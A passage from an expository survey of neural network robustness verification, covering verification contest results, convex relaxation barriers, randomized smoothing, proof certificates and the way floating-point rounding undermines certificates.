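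Certified training reduces accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) include results for six image classifiers from certified training in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, with 10,000 test images per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps.

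| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

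Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN proves robust. When the verifier times out, we don't know whether the image is robust, so we sometimes can't tell which of two networks is more robust. At radius 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the network of standard width. But the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide network and from 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard one, so either could be more robust.

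The networks trained for the larger radius of 8/255 cause far fewer timeouts, although their regions are four times as wide in every coordinate. Their lower accuracy explains only part of this, because a misclassified image is its own counterexample and needs no search. Even among correctly classified images, the wide network's share of timeouts falls from about 17% at the smaller radius to about 2% at the larger one, probably because training for a larger radius leaves fewer units unstable. However, the wide network trained for the larger radius misclassifies more than two images in five.

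### Results from the verification contest

The contest runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The time limits for one set of problems may add up to six hours, though a few sets exceed this. In 2026 the average limit per instance in the regular track ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the set. The regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 instances, compared with 16 sets and 2,699 instances in 2025. These are the results of five of the 13 tools in 2026:

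| Tool | Main method | Settled | Share | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch and bound | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | mixture of methods | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | attack and bounds, no splitting | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |

"Incorrect" includes reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021, and in 2025 it settled 2,575 instances, or 95.4%. The remaining instances mostly ended in a timeout, an error or "unknown". The regular track gained harder problems in 2026, so the slightly lower share that year doesn't mean the tool got worse.

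Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on a GPU.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives only a rough idea of how much splitting contributes, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. A simple attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs need more than a single round of bounds.

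The overall shares also depend heavily on one set of easy problems. Almost a third of the instances concern two small sentence classifiers, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Its results on individual sets vary much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 | 2025 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 2026 |
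| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 | 2025 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 2026 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 | 2025 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | up to 20 min on average | 18 of 18 | 2025 |

Verification methods have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, each within the limit of just under two minutes. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the share of instances that α,β-CROWN settled rose from 64.5% in 2025 to 80% in 2026, a difference too large to attribute to the random choice of images alone.

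The number of parameters in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed the transformer problems, left out images that an attack or a simple bound could settle. The team also filtered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images. Results on these filtered sets understate how often a verifier would succeed on images chosen at random. The transformers also contain operations such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and has no linear pieces, so fixing the state of each ReLU unit doesn't make the problem linear.

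In 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 of 200 properties on the CIFAR-100 classifiers as proved, far more than any other tool. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at most 171 could be true, and at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. On some large networks, NNV uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Easy instances of a hard problem

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so typical instances can still be easy. Even the networks from the hardness proof are not necessarily slow to verify.

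The contest also tests verifiers directly on networks much like the one in Bollig's reduction. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the zonotope-based tool CORA settled all 100. A formula with 100 variables is small for modern 3-SAT solvers, so this doesn't show that the verifiers could settle much larger ones.

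The other tools did worse, and their results were uneven. PyRAT found a counterexample for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. This fits the difference between NP and coNP, since only satisfiable formulas are guaranteed to have short certificates.

### Spreading the work over several processors

Branch and bound suits GPUs because the cases are independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the library underlying α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in a single pass. Memory then becomes the limit, since the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds normally have to fit on one GPU. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, the weights alone take about 4 GB.

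Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques used to train large models and test them on two GPUs. The first, tensor parallelism, divides the weights and the coefficients between the GPUs. On the layer above, this reduced the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. But it uses intervals for units in the middle of each divided part, which loosens the bounds. The loosening was negligible for a network with two layers of 256 units. With six such layers, the bounds moved by more than 700, too much for them to prove a small margin positive.

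The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Each GPU assembles a layer's full weight matrix just before using it and deletes it afterwards. The bounds are bitwise identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory on wide networks falls by 34–39%. Each GPU still performs the full computation, so the method doesn't save time.

It also leaves the main obstacle in place, which is that the adjustable slopes α take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound. Neither technique was designed to divide these slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for one instance of the larger CIFAR-100 network. But α,β-CROWN already settles most instances for such networks on one 24 GB GPU, so the proof shows that the method works but not that it extends what verifiers can settle. Neither technique reduces the number of cases, which can still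 grow exponentially.

### How large the settled networks and regions are

VGG16 is the largest network in the contest. Its 18 instances perturb anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the properties and found a counterexample to the other. The instances cover only small perturbations of individual images, and 18 are too few to show that a verifier could certify VGG16 on most photographs.

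Verifiers can handle much larger regions when the network has few inputs. In one set of problems, the verifier must check whether a safety certificate for a control system holds in every state within given limits, not just near one state. These networks have two to six inputs and up to about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances in both years. Few inputs also help with large networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 instances for image generators combined with classifiers, which have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary.

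Large language models are far beyond this range. The largest open ones are transformers with more than a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The transformers in the contest that take whole images as input have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The verifiers still left more than a third of the instances unsettled in 2025, although each colour value could change by only one step out of 255.

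This gap remains for the sentence classifiers. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network, with 128 hidden units, that classifies the list. The region is the smallest box containing the lists for a sentence and some of its rewordings. A proof covers every point in that box, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and the language model remains unverified.

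## What does a verifier lose by giving up exactness?

An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust on the whole region. Otherwise the verifier returns "don't know", and the network may or may not be robust. For example, a verifier that uses only the triangle relaxation returns "don't know" for the two-unit network from the first section, even though that network is robust.

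In return, the verifier runs in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, it must answer "don't know" for some robust networks, because a polynomial-time verifier that recognised every robust network would decide robustness exactly.

### The barrier for relaxations that treat one unit at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that most fast verifiers of the time, which relaxed each unit using only the range of its z, could never give a better bound than the linear program that uses the triangle for every unit. They then measured how good this bound is. Computing it takes two linear programs per hidden unit, one for each end of its range, and then more for the margin. The experiments took over 22 CPU-years.

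The table shows bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed change. The networks classify handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Training | Change per pixel | Attack (lower bound) | Exact search | Best triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
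| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact search was limited to an hour per image, and it gives a range for the robust error where some images reached that limit. In the second row, it proved that the robust error is at most 34.37%, but the best triangle bound shows only that it is at most 61.59%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network is robust but no verifier limited to triangles can prove it. The gap is under three percentage points for the third network, whose training had adapted it to this kind of relaxation.

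*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past the barrier while still treating one unit at a time, by using more information than the range of z. The maximum of two numbers shows how this can help. A network can compute it with a single unit, as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, z lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle limits the unit's output to at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The network's output is then at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1,1), although the true maximum is 1. But the unit's output is also at most 1 − x₂ everywhere on the square. Adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1 on the network's output. This inequality involves x₂ itself, so a verifier that uses only the range of z can't derive it.

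### Which functions the triangle can bound exactly

Using a different network for the same function cannot always avoid the loss. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every box.

A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so in some small box centred on the line x₁ = x₂, each unit either keeps its state throughout or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues show that on such a box the whole network can do no better than the one-unit network above, whose upper bound is too high by half the box's side length.

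This failure is surprising because the maximum is easy to bound. It never decreases when an input grows, so its largest value on a box is at the corner where every input is largest.

The triangle relaxation does better with a single input. For every piecewise linear function of one variable that is monotone or convex, some network computes it with exact triangle bounds on every interval. Plain interval bounds achieve this for monotone functions but not for some convex ones, such as |x|. Baader and colleagues leave open whether the triangle relaxation is enough for the other piecewise linear functions of one variable. Relaxing all the units of a layer together is enough for all of them.

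### Relaxing whole layers together

With more inputs and layers, even the tightest joint relaxation of each layer can fail. The following example is from Mao and colleagues, with a constant subtracted to turn the output into a margin. On the square from −1 to 1, let

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and let later layers compute the margin |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| − 0.5.

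The first layer can output (2,0) and (0,2), but whenever both outputs are positive, they sum to at most 1. It therefore never outputs (1,1), and the margin is always at least 0.5. But (1,1) lies halfway between (2,0) and (0,2), so every convex set that contains the layer's outputs also contains (1,1), where the margin would be −0.5. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time must therefore return "unknown", even if it computes the exact convex hull of each layer's outputs.

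Mao and colleagues prove that this can happen on every input polytope with more than one point. For any error T, some network has a true minimum at least T above the bound from the exact layer hulls. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error large, but it also enlarges the margin. They show that the error can be arbitrarily large relative to the true values as well.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem. In the example, u₁ and u₂ are never negative, so we can insert any number of ReLU layers that pass them on unchanged. With enough of these, no run of consecutive layers covering, say, half the network contains both the first layer and the layers that compute the margin. Mao and colleagues prove that the error can still be arbitrarily large when the layers relaxed together make up any fixed fraction of the network less than 1. The hull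 of the entire network gives exact bounds, but computing them is the original problem.

For every ReLU network and every input polytope, there is another network that computes the same function on that polytope and has exact bounds under the layer-by-layer relaxation. The proof appends a few units that clip the output at its true minimum and maximum. Building the new network requires already knowing those values, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable algorithm.

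Mao and colleagues contrast this theorem with the impossibility result of Baader and colleagues, but the conditions differ. Baader and colleagues require one network to have exact bounds on every box, whereas here the region is fixed before we choose the network. Once the region is fixed, clipping works for the triangle and even for intervals. For example,

1 − ReLU(1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

equals the maximum on the square from 0 to 1, and its upper bound is exactly 1 under any of these relaxations, because a ReLU output is never negative. The maximum of two numbers still shows a real advantage of joint relaxations. If a verifier uses the hull of the unit's output together with both inputs, the original one-unit network has exact bounds on every box.

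Tighter relaxations can also reduce the number of cases in branch and bound. Mao and colleagues prove that the layer hull never needs more cases than a one-unit relaxation to compute exact bounds, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Their comparison assumes that the one-unit method keeps splitting until every unit is fixed. A real verifier stops as soon as the bound is positive, so the theorem doesn't establish how many fewer cases the layer hull would need in practice. To limit computation, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes joint bounds only for a few units, which it selects using rules that branch and bound uses to decide where to split.

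### When only a few pixels may change

Convex relaxations face another difficulty when the allowed region isn't convex. In a few-pixel attack, the attacker may change any t pixels by any amount. If t = 1, the attacker may change only the first pixel or only the second, but the average of the two resulting images differs from the original in both pixels, so it is outside the allowed region.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the convex hull of this region exactly. Each pixel's change can be expressed as a fraction of the largest possible change in the same direction. The hull consists of the images within the pixel limits whose fractions add up to at most t. In a colour image, a pixel's fraction is the largest among its colour channels.

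A linear function has the same minimum on a region as on its convex hull, so a verifier that bounds the network by linear functions loses nothing by using the hull. The minimum is easy to find. The verifier computes how much each pixel alone could lower the function, then subtracts the t largest amounts from the function's value at the original image. For example, suppose the function is 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, the image is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), every pixel must stay between −1 and 1, and t = 2. The function's value at the image is 3.95, and the three pixels can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55, so the minimum is 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 = −10.6.

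| Region | Amount subtracted | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels within their limits | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| Convex hull | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
| Fractions add up to at most 2, no pixel limits | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

The last bound is the loosest because it lets a single pixel reach twice its limit. In high dimensions this third region has almost the same volume as the hull, so volume is a poor measure of the bounds' tightness. Earlier work used the rule of the t largest amounts for greyscale images with values from 0 to 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend it to colour images and other limits.

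The hull alone rarely proves robustness when the attacker may change any pixel. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, an exact verifier found that 61 of 70 correctly classified images were robust to any change in a single pixel. The new bounds proved robustness for none of them. On handwritten digits, the bounds proved robustness for 94 of 97 images with a fully connected network, but for none of 94 with a large convolutional one.

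They are more useful inside CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. An image of 784 pixels has about 16 billion sets of four pixels, far too many to check one by one. CoVerD covers these with larger sets, and previously had to prove robustness when all the pixels in a larger set could change at once. With the hull, it needs to allow only t of them to change, so it can use larger and therefore fewer sets. On CoVerD's hardest robust instances, the hull made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

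### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier instead of relaxing the original one. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on them, and returns the most frequent class. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, so the original network may still misclassify points very close to the input.

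Let p be the probability that the network returns the most likely class on a noisy copy. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier keeps its prediction within the Euclidean distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The formula holds because moving the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, and the class keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero. Nothing in this argument depends on the inside of the network, so its size and activation functions don't matter.

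Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a typical procedure on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. It picks the class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then uses 10,000 more to compute a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is below 0.5, the classifier abstains. If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the chosen class, the bound is about 0.89 and the certified radius is about 0.31. If all 10,000 do, the radius is still only about 0.80, and it would rise to about 0.95 if all of 100,000 copies did.

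The user may therefore conclude that the smoothed classifier is robust within R, unless the sampling was unlucky. At α = 0.001, an average of up to ten in every 10,000 certificates could rest on a wrong bound. Sampling is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

*Position* (2025) gives a version of the formula that also uses an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up:

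R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

This can certify an image even when no class has a majority. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the radius is about 0.09.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) therefore choose the noise level σ separately for each image. The classifier's certificate is valid only where σ stays the same, so they also smooth and certify the component that chooses σ, and use the smaller of the two certified radii. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up, and prediction takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 is 15.6–20.0% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise.

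The network also has to cope with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an earlier method that uses uniform noise and measures radii in Manhattan distance. On CIFAR-10, the earlier method certifies 69.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 29.2% at radius 3 if the network was trained on noisy images. With ordinary training, both figures are about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

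### Comparing certificates on CIFAR-10

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several verifiers on the same networks for changes of limited Euclidean size. The first network below was trained on attacked images, and the second was trained to keep its Lipschitz constant small. The percentages are certified accuracies, and the times are averages per image.

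| Method | Attack-trained, radius 32/255 | Small Lipschitz constant, radius 24/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 0% (0.4 s) | 39% (0.2 s) |
| α-CROWN, no splitting | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 7.5% (2.2 s) |
| β-CROWN, with splitting | 12.5% (122 s) | 20% (97 s) |
| SDP-CROWN, no splitting | 9% (8.0 s) | 49% (4.8 s) |
| New method, no splitting | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 51.5% (2.9 s) |
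| New method, with splitting | 49% (49.1 s) | 54% (8.7 s) |
| Upper limit from attacks | 63.5% | 55.5% |

Without splitting, the new method is incomplete, yet it certifies far more images than β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier. β-CROWN is complete, but that guarantees an answer only with unlimited time, and here the limit was 150 seconds per image. Its bounds are loose for Euclidean balls because it encloses each layer's possible values in a box. In a layer of 1,000 units, the corners of a box around a ball are about 32 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN adds an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, and the new method also tracks how the weights rotate and stretch the region.

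Another way to get tight bounds is to design the network for them. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses weight matrices that preserve Euclidean distance, so every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and multiplying the constants loosens the bound only slightly. One run of the network then gives a certified radius, with no sampling and no probability of error.

The next table puts the different kinds of certificate side by side. The first row is from the 2026 verification contest.

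| Certificate | Allowed change | Certified accuracy | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound after certified training | 2/255 per colour value | 66.04% | this network is robust |
| Chiu and colleagues, no splitting | Euclidean, 32/255 | 39.5% | this network is robust |
| LipNeXt | Euclidean, 36/255 | 81.7% | this network is robust |
| Smoothing with uniform noise | Manhattan, 0.5 | 69.8% | the smoothed classifier is robust, with a small chance of error |

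These figures don't show which method is better, because the networks and the regions differ. A box that allows each colour value to change by 2/255 reaches a Euclidean distance of 0.43 at its corners but only 0.008 along a single axis. It therefore neither contains the Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 (about 0.14) nor lies inside it. A Euclidean certificate does imply a Manhattan certificate with the same radius, but not vice versa.

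The second and third rows have similar regions, and most of the difference between them comes from the networks. Attacks show that even a perfect verifier could not give the attack-trained network a certified accuracy above 63.5%. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at a slightly larger radius, with 512 million parameters and extra synthetic training images. It does much worse on ImageNet, where a version with two billion parameters, trained for a Euclidean radius of 1, classifies 41.0% of images correctly and certifies 22.4%.

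## Can a verdict of "robust" be checked without trusting the verifier?

Anyone can check a verdict of "not robust" by running the network on the counterexample that comes with it. A verdict of "robust" means that no counterexample exists, which no number of runs can confirm. NNV's wrong "robust" verdicts in the 2025 contest were discovered only because another tool found counterexamples.

A verifier can remove much of this doubt by writing out a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. The user then has to trust only the checker. But some proofs are too long to write out. Most also describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas networks in practice round their results.

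### A proof for the two-unit network

For a verifier that splits the problem into cases, a proof can consist of the tree of splits and a reason for each final case. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such proofs to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, and knew of no earlier verifier that produced them. Each reason is a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction, as in the proof of Khachiyan and colleagues.

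For the two-unit network from the first section, let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the units. A counterexample has a margin of zero or less, so y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.5. The same splits as in the section on complete verifiers give three final cases:

| Case | A counterexample needs | Add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First off | y₂ ≥ 2.5 | y₂ ≤ 2 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| First on, second off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5 | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
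| Both on | 2x₁ ≥ 2.5 | x₁ ≤ 1, twice | 0 ≥ 0.5 |

The inequality y₂ ≤ 2 in the first row needs its own proof, which the tree stores as a lemma. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives z₂ ≤ 2, and if z is at most some non-negative number, so is ReLU(z). Marabou uses eight rules of this kind.

The checker goes through the tree from the top. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the "on" and "off" cases of one unit, so they cover every possibility. It compares each lemma with the list of permitted rules, and in each final case it only multiplies and adds. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found the multipliers.

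Certificates can also speed up the search, because the multipliers show the unit states that a contradiction depends on. Isac and colleagues proposed using them for clause learning, and *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that does so.

### What the proofs cost

Isac and colleagues tested their version of Marabou on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of the 180 cases. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the original problems. Together the proofs had over 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per proof.

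The check failed in 77 of these final cases, across 16 proofs, probably because of rounding errors in the multipliers. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one in under 20 seconds. So the verdicts were right even though parts of the proofs were wrong.

Marabou simplifies the problem before it starts recording these proofs, so a mistake in that step could go unnoticed. Isac and colleagues also switched off the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs, and the 5.7% probably doesn't include the speed lost by doing so. Two years later, proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

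Memory is another limit. During a search, Marabou can tighten the ranges of its variables thousands of times, and many of these steps aren't used in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore don't store a proof of each step. For each variable, they keep two lists of multipliers, which derive its current lower and upper bounds from the bounds given at the start of the case or added by lemmas. This keeps the proof of each case compact, but the proof tree still grows with every split. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

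### Proving the checker correct

Proving the verifier correct would make certificates unnecessary, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) considers this impractical for large programs optimised for speed. A certificate checker is small enough that proving it correct is realistic. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too.

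Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a system in which one can both run a program and prove theorems about it. Their checker, Imarabou, uses exact arithmetic. They proved that

- a Farkas certificate it accepts really does rule out every solution,
- the "on" and "off" cases of a unit cover all possibilities, and
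- Marabou's eight ReLU rules are valid.

They have not yet combined these results into a single theorem that every proof tree Imarabou accepts rules out every counterexample.

The added reliability takes much more computing time. On 90 problems from robot navigation, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and Imarabou about 106 seconds, over 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the theorems easier to prove, so a faster version may be possible.

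Rocq-NN-Roll, a tool mentioned in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, uses a solver that its developers proved correct, so it does not need certificates. The solver uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by combining inequalities in pairs, so the number of inequalities can grow very quickly.

### Why some proofs have to be long

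Some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any format unless NP = coNP. Robustness is coNP-complete, so short proofs for all robust networks would put every problem in coNP in NP. This argument doesn't identify which instances need long proofs.

A proof tree can also be long when a short proof exists in another format. Take an odd number n of inputs between 0 and 1. Let dist(x) be the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let the margin be

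dist(x₁) + … + dist(xₙ) + |x₁ + … + xₙ − n/2|.

A network with 2n + 2 ReLU units computes this margin, since dist(x) = 0.5 − |x − 0.5|. The margin is always at least 0.5, and the proof is short. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes their sum a whole number, which is at least 0.5 away from n/2. Rounding changes the sum by at most the total of the distances, so the distances and the last term together are at least 0.5.

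Suppose a verifier splits on the units and uses the triangle relaxation on the original box. Each useful split decides whether one input is above or below 0.5. If the verifier has decided fewer than half of the inputs in a case, we can set those inputs to 1 or 0 accordingly and give the others a common value that brings the sum to n/2. The relaxation allows an undecided input to have distance 0 wherever it lies, so the bound on the margin is 0 and the case remains open. The verifier must therefore decide more than half of the inputs to close any case, and the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) final cases. For 101 inputs, that is about 2 × 10^15. Robert Jeroslow described the same effect for integer programs in 1974.

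Proving that a vertex list is complete means showing that no vertex is missing, and the certificate is structured like a proof of robustness. The tiles from the section on bounded polyhedra cover every direction, just as the branches of a proof tree cover every activation pattern. But it is still unknown whether every complete list for a polytope has a short proof, whereas robustness is coNP-complete even on a box.

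### When rounding makes a verdict wrong

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. The common format float32 has 24 binary digits, and float64 has 53. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. They prove that a verifier can be right about the network in exact arithmetic but wrong about the program that runs it.

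In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) documented such errors in MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They took 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs and adjusted the brightness of each until MIPVerify only just declared it robust. They then searched for counterexamples by running the networks in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, with five ways of computing the convolutions (sums over small patches of the image). In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, they found an allowed image that the network classified differently.

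These images were chosen to be borderline, so 82 out of 320 isn't an error rate for ordinary images. The result also depended on the implementation, since a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 failures. Jia and Rinard point out that allowing for rounding by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 gives no guarantee, because the errors may be larger than the allowance.

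Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem either, because the network still rounds when it runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrates this with a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions and a bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant. Murray found inputs that the certifier wrongly certified as robust for all three networks tested, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search starting from ordinary test images found no errors at the usual radii.

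An attacker who chooses the weights can exploit these rounding errors. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. With exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding loses smaller differences. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

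A proof that Imarabou accepts has the same limitation, since it too concerns the network with exact arithmetic.

### What current tools do about rounding

Most leading verifiers don't account for rounding error. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own computations. PyRAT accounts for rounding error in its own computations by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up.

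A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including every floating-point operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. In its basic configuration, ESBMC proved 76 properties and found 86 violations, all correctly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another tool, PeSCo, reported 10 false properties as true.

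Murray's own method keeps the Lipschitz check but requires a larger margin. It bounds how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the region and adds this bound to the threshold the margin must exceed. The method rejected all the false certificates described above. To reject fewer correct certificates, it can also run the network in float64 and measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

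The table compares this version with GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that also accounts for rounding in the network. The percentages are certified accuracies, first for exact arithmetic and then for a network running in float32:

| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
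| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

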